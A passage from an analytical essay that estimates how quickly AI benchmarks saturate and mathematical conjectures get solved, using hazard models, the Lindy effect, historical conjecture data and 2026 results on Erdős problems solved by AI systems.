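| Explanation | What it would take to produce the two shares | Median time until the old benchmark saturates |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard falls with age | A 43% drop each time the age doubles | More than 150 years |
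| Later releases have a higher hazard | 0.13 a year for the older group, 0.56 for the younger | 5 years |
| The hazard recently rose for all benchmarks | 0.05 a year until a year ago, 0.56 since | 15 months |
| Saturated benchmarks drop out of the sample | A constant 0.56 a year, with 96% of the saturated older ones missing | 15 months |
| Saturation reverses | Saturated benchmarks recover after 17 months on average | 10 months |

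### Which explanations are plausible?

A Lindy effect, meaning a hazard that falls with age, would have to be implausibly strong to explain the whole gap. The first row of the table corresponds to a Weibull shape of 0.19, well below the 0.74 that best fitted the prizes and below even the lower limit of 0.32. Few people would expect any language benchmark from 2019 to last until the 2170s. A weaker Lindy effect could still explain part of the gap, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and the easy ones saturate first. However, Akhtar and colleagues emphasise that exposure accumulates as developers repeatedly tune their models against the same test and its questions leak into training data. This would tend to raise the hazard with age.

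The sample is probably missing some saturated benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept only those that appeared in at least five reports and had leaderboards that included recent models. Developers have little reason to keep reporting a test on which every model gets nearly full marks. But the loss would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. If developers had dropped half of the saturated older benchmarks, 93% of the remainder would still be saturated, and if they had dropped four fifths, 85% would be. The sample also includes tests that language models mastered years ago, such as GLUE and SQuAD.

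The same filter can remove young benchmarks, because one that saturates within a few months of release may never appear in five reports. If many such benchmarks are missing, the true share for the younger group is higher than 42.9%, and the gap is larger than it seems.

Reversal is possible because the index measures only how close together the top scores are. LiveBench, a benchmark whose creators regularly update its questions, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. One much better model could quickly lower the index. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that ended with a breakthrough. However, an average recovery time of 17 months is hard to believe because it would have to include benchmarks like MATH-500, where the best model can gain less than one percentage point.

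The index can also be high from the day a benchmark comes out. A benchmark with 1,000 questions and scores near 50% already counts as highly saturated if five leading models score within about 7.5 points of each other. If several companies have models of similar strength, a new benchmark may meet the study's threshold at once. This would raise the share of younger benchmarks counted as saturated even if none had worn out, and make the constant-hazard calculation misleading.

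### Do newer benchmarks fall faster?

The remaining explanation is that benchmarks now saturate faster than they used to. Researchers were describing such a change before ChatGPT came out. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Ott and colleagues had enough data to sort 1,079 curves of record scores by shape. Of these, 460 rose fairly steadily, 378 flattened early, and 241 stayed flat for a time and then jumped. They concluded that many benchmarks quickly stop showing progress and that this was especially true of the recent past.

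A flat curve can mean that models have reached the maximum score, that progress has stalled, or that researchers have lost interest. Missing data can also flatten a curve, and Ott and colleagues estimated that their source captured only about a third of record-setting results. Still, of the 619 curves that flattened at some point, 241 later jumped, which supports the idea that stagnation is often temporary.

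Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe very fast progress. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, covers three difficult benchmarks from 2023. By 2024, the best score had risen by 48.9 percentage points on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), by 18.8 points on MMMU (problems combining text and images), and from 4.4% to 71.7% on SWE-bench (fixing real software problems). Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports a gain of 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions in many subjects. It also says that tests meant to be challenging for years saturate in months, although a later passage says harder tests stay useful for "only a few years".

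The host of Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* similarly says that most benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, says GPQA was saturated in the winter of 2025, two years after its release. GPQA was unusually expensive to build because experts checked each other's questions. These are informed impressions, not estimates from a defined sample.

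A few well-known benchmarks seem to show lifetimes getting shorter:

- ImageNet, an image-recognition test from 2009, still drove progress for many years. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that the best score, 91% in 2021, rose by only 0.1 points in 2022.
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, lasted about four years. According to Understanding AI, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024.
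- GPQA lasted two years.

This comparison has the same bias as an average of solved prizes, however, since a recent benchmark that has already saturated can't have lasted long. A fair comparison would look at benchmarks of different generations at the same age. The one-year gains that Stanford HAI reported come close to this and show no clear acceleration. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which came out more than a year after GPQA, rose 30 points in a year, less than the 48.9-point rise on GPQA.

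Later benchmarks are also harder by design. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends designing new benchmarks so that leading models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. It quotes Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, who advises aiming for "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models three times better would still score zero. Understanding AI reports that the best model scored 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam when the benchmark came out, and that Google's Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%. If each generation of benchmarks is harder than the last, similar lifetimes would mean that AI progress has kept pace with the increase in difficulty.

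### Age, date and release date

The hazard of saturation could depend on a benchmark's age, on the current date or on the date of its release. Age could matter through exposure, the current date through the strength of available models, and the release date through the difficulty that its creators chose. No dataset can fully separate these effects, because

age = current date − release date

and any two of the three quantities fix the third.

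Suppose that a benchmark's hazard falls by 20% with each year of age and depends on nothing else. The hazards would be exactly the same if age had no effect, but every benchmark's hazard fell by 20% with each calendar year and each later year of release raised it by 25%. In 2026, both descriptions put the hazard of a 2020 benchmark at 26% of its value at release, and that of a 2024 benchmark at 64%. More benchmarks or more years of data wouldn't show which description is right, since they are the same formula written in different ways.

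Comparing challenges with different start dates can separate the effect of age from that of calendar date only if later challenges are not systematically harder or easier. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring difficulty directly, for example by the best model's score at release, instead of using the release date as a stand-in. They can also look for sudden changes, because only steady trends can be attributed interchangeably to age, calendar date or release date. If the hazard jumps at the same time for many benchmarks of different ages, that points to a calendar effect.

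Burnham describes three such jumps. Many language tests saturated around the release of GPT-4, some mathematics tests when reasoning models appeared, and a further group when AI coding agents began to work well. The jumps affected some benchmarks more than others. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks saturated completely, while GPQA scores rose sharply but did not saturate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* forecasts that, if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 probably no benchmark from 2026 or earlier, whatever its age, will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

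Forecasting doesn't require separating the steady trends as long as they continue. In that case, the two descriptions in the example give the same forecast of each benchmark's hazard in every future year. Their forecasts would differ only if one of the trends broke, for instance because benchmark creators could no longer make their tests harder.

A snapshot is much less informative. Akhtar and colleagues compared all benchmarks at about the same date, so a benchmark's age depends only on its release date. Their regression therefore can't show whether the age effect comes from exposure or from differences between generations. It also can't show how the hazard changed over time, which is why the forecasts in the table range from ten months to more than 150 years. Repeating the study every few months would narrow this range quickly. If the hazard recently rose for all benchmarks, about half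 of the unsaturated older ones should saturate within 15 months, whereas almost none would under the strong Lindy effect.

For now, the evidence favours a calendar effect over a strong Lindy effect, because the successive jumps have a known cause and a strong Lindy effect would require implausibly long lifetimes. But a recent rise in the hazard probably isn't the whole explanation. It would require a hazard of only about 5% a year before the rise, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of flattened curves that Ott and colleagues had already found by 2022.

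### Saturated but unsolved

Saturation differs from solving a challenge, because the saturation index has no pass mark and depends on how five models compare. If one model jumped to 90% while the fifth-best stayed at 50%, the leader might solve the challenge, but the index would be close to zero. Conversely, LiveBench has a very high index, although models still miss about a fifth of the marks.

Models can still fail some tasks on a test where scores are near the maximum. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong. It is something of a trick question, and people get it wrong too. Faulty questions can also keep a perfect model below 100%. Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter cites a review that found invalid-question rates of 2% to 42% on nine benchmarks,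 with the highest rate on GSM8K. However, the chapter's chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which suggests they are shares of the 50 most suspicious questions, not of the whole test.

To estimate how long challenges last, a researcher would therefore need to choose a pass mark for each benchmark and find when a model first reached it. That date can differ from the date of saturation. Grok 4 scored 87% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. With a pass mark of 85%, that challenge was solved within about 20 months of its release, several months before Burnham considered GPQA saturated.

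## What do the records of mathematical conjectures show?

Mathematicians have published conjectures, statements they think are true but can't prove, for centuries. Benchmarks for language models go back about a decade, and the oldest of the thirteen AI prizes dates from 1980. Conjectures therefore form the longest record of how long hard problems stay open, although people, not AI systems, did nearly all the work it covers. A conjecture usually has a known author and year, and it is settled by a proof or a counterexample that others can check.

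AI developers now test their models on the same problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes testing models on open research problems as a regular part of development. In May 2026, one of them found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Researchers can use the older record to test whether a conjecture's hazard used to depend on its age, then use the 2026 results to check whether that hazard still applies.

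### Eighteen solved problems

Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland made the 2010 *New Scientist* estimate that P versus NP had a roughly 50% chance of being solved by 2024. They collected the waiting times of 18 solved mathematical problems and calculated what share had been solved within a given number of years. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, recount the dispute that followed. One reader objected that the sample left out problems that were still open, the same bias that made the solved AI prizes look short-lived.

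In February 2011 the magazine printed a second objection, that past waiting times predict future ones only if the process is *stationary*. In a stationary process, a problem of a given age has the same chance of being solved in every era. There are many more mathematicians now than in 1850, and they have computers, the internet and more theorems to build on. In the terms used for benchmarks, the objection is that conjectures face a calendar effect.

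### 144 conjectures and a constant hazard

Hisano and Sornette tried to answer both objections with a larger sample. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures, searched for the years when each was posed and settled, and dropped 16 whose dates they could not establish. Mathematicians had solved 60 of the remaining 144 by January 2012.

The number of new conjectures on the list grew by about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population. This growth distorts the lifetimes that a historian can observe. A conjecture can have a lifetime of 100 years only if somebody posed it at least 100 years ago, when there were few new conjectures. If f(τ) is the true density of lifetimes, the observed density is proportional to

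e^(−0.02τ) · f(τ)

Even if lifetimes of 10 and 100 years were equally common, the list would contain about six times as many solved conjectures that lasted 10 years as ones that lasted 100. Estimating the hazard from the solved cases without correcting for this would therefore overstate it at old ages, which could hide a Lindy effect or make the hazard appear to rise with age.

To correct for this, Hisano and Sornette simulated how conjectures are posed and solved. They generated conjectures at a rate that grew by 2% a year, drew a lifetime for each one from a chosen distribution, and adjusted the distribution until the simulated list resembled the real one in the lifetimes of the solved conjectures, the ages of the open ones and the ratio between the two groups. They fitted only lifetimes and ages of at least 20 years, because the real list seemed to be missing many younger cases. This left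 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones.

A constant hazard of 1% a year and three other distributions all fitted well, and Hisano and Sornette found no significant difference among the four. They preferred the constant hazard because it was the simplest. The choice has little effect on a new conjecture's estimated chance of lasting a century, but a large effect on estimates for a conjecture that is already old. The table below gives median remaining lifetimes calculated from their published parameters, assuming those parameters are all in years.

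| Fitted distribution | New conjecture | At age 50 | At age 100 | At age 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (constant hazard) | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years |
| Inverse Gaussian | 60 years | 32 years | 31 years | 33 years |
| Lognormal | 67 years | 76 years | 97 years | 133 years |
| Burr type III | 15 years | 215 years | 390 years | 720 years |

Under the inverse Gaussian, a conjecture that has lasted 50 years has about half as long left as a new one. Under the lognormal, the remaining lifetime grows with age, and under the Burr distribution it grows to more than three times the age. Hisano and Sornette say that distributions with an exponential tail fitted slightly better than heavier-tailed ones, which is weak evidence against the last row. However, the sample of 122 conjectures was too small to distinguish a Lindy effect from its opposite.

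They also thought that conjectures lasting between a few years and a few decades were probably badly underrepresented, because lists of famous problems suffer from late entry. About half a dozen solved conjectures departed clearly from their best model. In their abstract, they call the process too non-stationary, and the data too scarce, for a meaningful conclusion. They present the 1% rate only as one they could not reject.

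The missing young cases matter most for the Lindy effect. If many conjectures are resolved within a few years of being posed and then forgotten, the true hazard is high at first and drops later. This drop wouldn't appear in a list of famous problems or in the fit from age 20 onwards. The record is therefore compatible with a strong Lindy effect in the first two decades and almost none afterwards.

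The hazard may also have risen over calendar time. In Hisano and Sornette's best fits for 1850 to 2000, the total number of solutions grew by about 3.5% a year, compared with 2% for the number of conjectures posed. A hazard that increases as mathematics grows would produce this difference. Part of the difference may instead arise because a list that starts with few problems takes time to build up a stock of old ones to solve.

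### A second list from the same source

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gathered mathematical conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020 and drew a Kaplan-Meier curve (Bergal, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). An exponential with a half-life of 117 years fits the curve closely, which corresponds to a hazard of about 0.6% a year.

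The fit leaves out the curve's last point, at an age of 750 years, because the curve reaches zero there and the spreadsheet function couldn't take the logarithm of zero. Bergal thinks the point would have fitted reasonably well anyway. As with the AI prizes, the end of the curve is based on very few cases.

Bergal lists several ways memory could distort the data. People may remember an old conjecture better if somebody solved it. They may also remember very recent solutions better than older ones, and especially hard problems better than easy ones. These biases don't all push the half-life in the same direction, and Bergal doesn't estimate their size.

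Both studies drew their conjectures from Wikipedia, so they can't confirm each other as independent samples would. Their medians also differ, at 69 and 117 years. Taken at face value, though, both show that a conjecture's age has little predictive value.

### What the 41% for P versus NP means

Hisano and Sornette finish with a forecast of their own, a 41% chance that somebody would solve P versus NP by 2024. They say they combined the 1% rate with the growth in the number of mathematicians, but the constant rate alone gives the same figure. Stephen Cook posed the problem in its modern form in 1971, 53 years before 2024, and

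1 − exp(−0.01 × 53) = 1 − exp(−0.53) = 41%

This is the chance that a conjecture falls within 53 years of being posed. By January 2012, P versus NP had already survived about 41 of those years. A forecast made at that point should count only the 12 years that were left:

1 − exp(−0.01 × 12) = 1 − exp(−0.12) = 11%

If the hazard had grown by 2% a year from 2012, in line with the number of conjectures, the answer would have been 13%. The published figure is more than three times as high because it includes the chance of a solution in years that had already passed without one.

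The mistake also makes the forecast depend on the start date, which should be irrelevant. Counting from Gödel's 1956 letter instead of from 1971 raises the forecast from 41% to 49%. The corrected figure is 11% whatever the start date.

Arbesman and Courtland's 50% figure may have the same fault. If half of their 18 problems ended within 53 years and the hazard was constant, the chance of a solution between the end of 2010 and 2024 was only about one in six.

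P versus NP was still open in December 2026. Under the 1% rate in Hisano and Sornette's model, a problem that was open in January 2012 had an 86% chance of lasting that long. Its survival is only slight evidence for the model, since a rate three times as high would still have given the problem a 64% chance.

### A quarter of the problems in three months

A newer group of conjectures is a much harder test. Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website since 2023. Bloom and the research group Epoch AI turned 68 of the open ones into a benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that Bloom chose the problems that seemed most interesting and difficult. If a person solved any of them, the solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

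These conjectures fit the definition of an AI challenge better than most. All 68 were open in August 2026. To solve one, an AI system must prove the statement or its negation in Lean, and a proof checker checks whether the proof is valid. The 68 conjectures cover 65 problems, because one appears in three versions and another in two.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. Epoch AI had published no later count by 23 November. The list includes every solution, regardless of who found it or what form it took, so it records how long the conjectures lasted rather than any one model's score.

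Hisano and Sornette's rate makes a clear prediction for this group. There are 89 days between 1 August and 29 October, or 0.244 years, so the expected number of solutions is

68 × 0.01 × 0.244 = 0.17

The half-life from AI Impacts gives 0.10. The actual number was about a hundred times higher than either prediction.

If 51 of 68 conjectures are still open after a time T, the observed hazard is −ln(51/68)/T, or 0.288/T. This is 1.2 a year if T is measured from 1 August and 1.8 if it is measured from the end of that month. A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At 1.2 a year, a problem has a 70% chance of being solved within twelve months. A model had already solved five of the problems when Epoch AI published *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) on 1 September. Measured from that day, 12 of the remaining 63 were solved in 58 days, which gives a hazard of 1.3 a year.

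All of these figures are more than a hundred times the historical rate. The Lindy rule also predicts too few solutions. Every problem that Erdős posed or popularised was at least 30 years old in 2026, so the rule, which sets the annual hazard at one divided by a problem's age, gives at most 3.3% a year. Even if all 68 problems were only 30 years old, the expected number of solutions in the 89 days would be about 0.5.

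To explain the result, a hazard that rises with age would have to be above 1 a year for problems between 30 and 95 years old, and then hardly any of them would still have been unsolved in 2026. A calendar effect is the simpler explanation, as it is for the three famous problems solved in one week of November.

The jump was also recent. Bloom estimated that AI had solved between three and five Erdős problems of this calibre before the benchmark existed. If AI solved four of about 72 in the first eight months of 2026, the hazard from AI was roughly 9% a year over that period. This rough figure suggests that the rate rose more than tenfold while the problems aged by a few months.

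A forecaster who pooled the new cases with the old ones would miss how much faster the new ones were solved. Sixty solutions at 1% a year correspond to about 6,000 years of exposure, summed over all the conjectures. The Erdős group adds 17 solutions in fewer than 17 years of exposure, which raises the pooled rate only from 1% to 1.3%. A pooled average takes longer to respond to a change when the historical sample is larger and older.

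### How much came from a single release?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large batch of results from an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. It reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems (about 234) and settled special cases of another 27%.

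Epoch AI credits this release with solving many of the 68 conjectures at once, but doesn't give a number. The release can have been the first to solve at most 12, since five had already been solved by 1 September. Some of those 12 may have been solved elsewhere in September or later in October.

If the release did account for all 12, the group's record would be five solutions in August, none in September, 12 on one day in October and none in the rest of that month. A constant hazard describes such a sequence poorly. Extrapolating the average rate would give the remaining 51 conjectures a median remaining lifetime of five to seven months. A better forecast would be based on when somebody will next try a stronger model on them and how much stronger it will be.

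The 12 solutions would also be far from independent, because they would share one model and one publication date. The same release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a 2002 statement about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson writes that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years. The release also included a new result on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, a nineteenth-century question more than a hundred years older than the conjecture.

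### Repeated attempts on the same problem

Epoch AI's own runs show how much the problems in the group differ. In the official run, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then let GPT-6 Astra try again, often with a larger budget and a different setup.

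| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

These runs show that Ord's test of repeating an experiment on a single object can be applied to a challenge after all, because a model can attempt the same problem several times from scratch. If all the problems in the table were equally hard for GPT-6 Astra, each attempt would have had about a 7% chance of success, and the probability of six successes in six attempts on problem 74 would have been less than one in a million. The attempts had different budgets, but the differences were too small to explain this result.

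The hazards of these conjectures therefore vary widely, even though Bloom picked them all as difficult, so the easier ones can be solved first, leaving the harder ones. A new model quickly solves the problems it can, and further failures show that it probably can't solve the rest.

But the sorting is specific to the model. GPT-6 Astra had failed on each of the 63 conjectures still unsolved on 1 September, and had failed repeatedly on 56 of them. Twelve of the 63 had been solved by the end of October. On 1 September, then, the number of times the best available model had failed on a conjecture was a good predictor of how that model's next attempt would go, but a poor predictor of whether the conjecture would be solved in the next two months.

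### Did older problems hold out longer?

A direct test of age would compare the posing dates of the 17 solved conjectures with those of the 51 open ones. These dates are harder to establish than they seem. Erdős repeated favourite problems for decades, so a paper may mention a problem long after somebody first posed it. For example, Erdős and Richard Rado stated the sunflower conjecture in 1960, and Erdős was still offering money for its solution in 1981. For many problems, the papers give only a latest possible posing date.

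Erdős's problem 1, one of the solved problems, has a firm date. It asks how tightly one can pack whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem, and it dates from 1931, when he was 18. Adamczewski and Bloom consider it probably the oldest of his problems that was still open. GPT-6 Astra disproved it in August 2026, when the problem was 95 years old.

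If age made no difference, the oldest of 68 conjectures would be among the first five resolved about 7% of the time. Under a Lindy effect, this would happen less often. The fact that it happened is evidence against a Lindy effect, but it is one case, and people may notice it because the problem was the oldest.

The problems in the group also covered a limited range of ages, from about 30 to 95 years, so even under the Lindy rule the youngest would have only about three times the hazard of the oldest. With 17 solutions, many of them on the same day, a difference of this size would be hard to detect. A fourfold or fivefold difference might be detectable, which is reason enough to collect the dates when the problems were posed.

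### Solved problems without the failures

Research papers provide a far larger collection of ages. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used a language model to read 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had made a substantive contribution, such as constructing a proof. These papers contained 717 records of named open problems, of which 510 were labelled as fully resolved.

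Jin and colleagues found a posing year for 329 of the 717 records:

| Year posed | Records | Share of dated records |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1990 | 68 | 21% |
| 1990 to 1999 | 24 | 7% |
| 2000 to 2025 | 201 | 61% |
| 2026 | 36 | 11% |

The records don't show whether newer problems are easier for AI to solve. Of the dated records, 72% come from 2000 or later, but calculating a hazard by age also requires the number of problems of each age that people tried, which the table doesn't include. Suppose AI solved 50 problems from before 1990 and 200 from after 2000. If mathematicians had tried AI on 500 of the older problems and 10,000 of the newer ones, the success rates would be 10% and 2%, and the older problems would be the easier targets. If they had tried it on 5,000 of each, the rates would be 1% and 4%.

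Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts to solve problems with a chatbot. Adamczewski and Bloom, building on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because the total number of attempts is unknown.

The survey by Jin and colleagues lists the 50 oldest records with a full resolution, the latest of which date from 1989. At least 50 of the 68 records from before 1990, or 74%, were therefore labelled as resolved, compared with 71% of all 717. Among problems that appeared in a paper, the old ones were about as likely to be solved as the rest. Both percentages leave out failures, so the true hazard could still differ between old and newer problems.

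Some of the recorded ages may not show how long a problem was open. The oldest record on the list is the Ramanujan-Nagell theorem, posed in 1913, which Trygve Nagell proved in the 1940s. Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, also on the list, was proved decades ago too. The papers presumably gave new or computer-checked proofs of these known results. Jin and colleagues warn that their labels are based on authors' descriptions and that nobody has independently verified the resolutions. A problem listed as posed in 2026 may be one that the authors raised and answered in the same paper, so that it was open for only a few weeks.

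Errors like these can also change the recorded lifetime of a single problem by decades. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open in December 2025. The agent correctly answered 13 of the problems as intended, but nine of these already had a solution in the literature. A remark in a 1981 paper had answered one of them without its authors noticing. Feng and colleagues also discuss problem 707, which was never open because Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. They conclude that the problems their agent resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult, in which case their age shows how long they were neglected.

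The number of problems attempted is known in a few cases, including OpenAI's October release. *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its model tried about 4,000 research problems before the release.

| Trial | Problems attempted | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini agent, December 2025 | 700 Erdős problems | 4 with new solutions, two of them partial | 0.6% |
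| GPT-6 Astra, official run by September 2026 | 68 selected Erdős conjectures | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's internal model, by October 2026 | About 4,000 | About 234 in full | 6% |

The three trials used different budgets and problems of different difficulty, so the rise from 0.6% to 6% isn't a clean measure of progress. Selection can also change such rates a lot. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45%. They also report that the October results included 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. If the model tried all 500, it had some success on 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the other problems. Famous problems are usually old and many people have failed to solve them, but the model did not seem less likely to succeed on them.

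If the posing dates of all 4,000 problems were available, an analyst could divide solutions by attempts in each age group to see directly whether older problems are harder for a given model. The roughly 3,600 failures would be as useful for this as the 372 successes.

Dates of solution are less reliable than counts of attempts. *Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks all the problems on Bloom's website, and 177 of them changed to resolved between September 2025 and 17 October 2026. About 640 were unresolved at any time, so the hazard for an ordinary Erdős problem was roughly 25% a year. But the monthly counts vary between 3 and 28, partly because the database records when an entry was updated rather than when the problem was solved. It shows no problems changing to resolved in the first 17 days of October, even though OpenAI had already released its proofs.

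The number of unresolved problems barely changed over the same period, from 640 to 645, because Bloom's website also added 229 problems, most of them open. The total alone therefore doesn't show how many problems were resolved. Many of the added problems were already decades old, so an analyst would have to treat them as late entries.

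## What happens when compute and effort keep growing?

In 2026 the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's benchmark were solved about a hundred times faster than the record of older conjectures predicted. The problems had hardly aged, but far more work was going into them. This suggests an objection to every forecast based on calendar age, because such forecasts count a year of work in 2026 the same as a year of work in 1980.

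Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving estimates that AI research grows about 11% a year, based on a count of peer-reviewed papers. If the field had grown at that pace since 1980, it would do about 120 times as much work in 2026 as in 1980, and half of all the work since 1980 would fall in the last six or seven years. A challenge declared in 1980 would have faced little serious effort for most of its 46 years. A forecaster who counts years rather than effort would therefore overestimate its difficulty and expect a solution too late.

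### Counting work instead of years

*Cumulative effort*, E, is the total work put into a challenge so far, measured in researcher-years, compute or attempts. Suppose that every unit of work has the same small chance of solving the challenge, and that nobody knows how small. The gamma prior for an unknown hazard works here too, with b now measured in units of work. The chance that the challenge is still open after E units is

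S = (b/(b + E))^a

The expected chance of a solution per unit of work is a/(b + E). Multiplying it by the work done per year, E′, gives the hazard per year:

h = a·E′/(b + E)

The yearly hazard depends on how fast total effort grows relative to its size. If a challenge has a = 1 and b = 100 researcher-years, and people have already put 900 researcher-years into it, then adding 50 a year gives a hazard of 50/(100 + 900), or 5% a year. A sudden rise to 500 a year would lift the hazard to 50%. But if a challenge with the same a and b gets 500 researcher-years a year after 9,900 have already gone into it, its hazard is again 5%.

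The Lindy effect holds when a challenge's age is measured in work. With a = 1, the median remaining work equals b + E, so a challenge that is still unsolved after twice as much work can be expected to need about twice as much additional work. The median remaining lifetime in years is the time until b + E doubles.

### How long does the next doubling take?

If people do the same amount of work every year and b is small, doubling the total work takes as long as the challenge has been open. This is the familiar rule that the median remaining lifetime equals the age.

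If the work done per year rises in proportion to the challenge's age, t, total work grows as t² and doubles when t grows by a factor of √2. The median remaining lifetime is then √2 − 1, or 0.41, times the age. A 20-year-old challenge has a median of 8.3 years left, instead of the 20 it would have if yearly work were constant. If yearly work grows as t², the median is 0.26 times the age, and if it grows as t³, 0.19 times.

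More generally, Ord proves that if the hazard of each challenge is k·t^β, and k is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, the survival curve approaches a power law with exponent β + 1. Older challenges still have longer expected futures however large β is, but the effect weakens as β rises.

Exponential growth is different. If the total grows at a continuous rate g, the work done per year is g·E, and

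h = a·g·E/(b + E)

Once E is much larger than b, the hazard settles at a·g and the median remaining lifetime at ln 2/(a·g), whatever the challenge's age. Each unit of work becomes less likely to succeed, because a challenge's survival through more work is evidence that it is difficult, but the number of units per year rises at the same rate, so the two changes cancel. Ord likewise finds that the Lindy effect disappears once the hazard grows exponentially or faster, and suggests that this may help explain why human lifespans don't show the effect, since death rates rise exponentially in later life.

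The objection is therefore half right. If effort grows exponentially, a challenge's age is no longer a reason to expect it to stay unsolved for longer, but it isn't a reason to expect a solution soon either. For age to make a solution more likely, effort must grow faster than exponentially, or there must be some limit on how hard the challenge can be.

The earlier example of sorting, a group of 1,000 challenges, has such a limit. Half the challenges had a hazard of 0.2 a year and half had 0.01. The table compares the group's average hazard under constant effort with its average if work per year grows 11% annually.

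| Age | Average hazard with constant effort | With effort growing 11% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% a year | 10.5% a year |
| 10 | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 8.1% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 23% |

In the first ten years, sorting outweighs the growth in effort and the hazard falls. By age 20 the easy challenges have been solved, so the rest can't get much harder on average, while effort keeps growing. From then on, an old challenge becomes more likely to be solved with each passing year. This never happens under a gamma prior, which always allows for even harder challenges.

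### The choice of clock

The formula doesn't specify what counts as work, and different choices give very different forecasts. The figures below assume that a = 1, b is negligible, and work on the challenge began when somebody declared it.

| Growth in yearly effort | Median remaining lifetime at age 10 | At age 40 | Limit at high ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 40 years | None |
| 2% a year | 8.3 years | 22 years | 35 years |
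| 4.3% a year | 7.0 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 11% a year | 4.8 years | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |
| Fourfold each year | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

Growth of 2% a year is close to the growth in the number of new conjectures in Hisano and Sornette's list. According to Davidson's report, the effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. Its figure for AI research is 11%. Fourfold growth a year is a round number for compute. According to the same report, spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, while the price of computing had fallen by about a third a year on average since 1956. Together these trends imply that compute grew between four- and fivefold a year from 2012 to 2018.

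With slow growth, the Lindy effect lasts for most of the ages that matter in practice. At 2% growth a year, a 40-year-old challenge still has more than twice the median remaining lifetime of a 10-year-old one. At 11% a year, the effect has nearly disappeared by age 40. With compute as the clock, it disappears within a year or two.

The last row corresponds to a hazard of about 1.4 a year, close to the 1.2 to 1.3 a year at which the Erdős benchmark problems were solved between August and October 2026. The match is probably a coincidence. AI solved problems of that kind at a rate of only about 9% a year in the first eight months of 2026, and there is no evidence that compute grew fifteen times more slowly then. Also, the value a = 1 doesn't come from data on mathematical problems.

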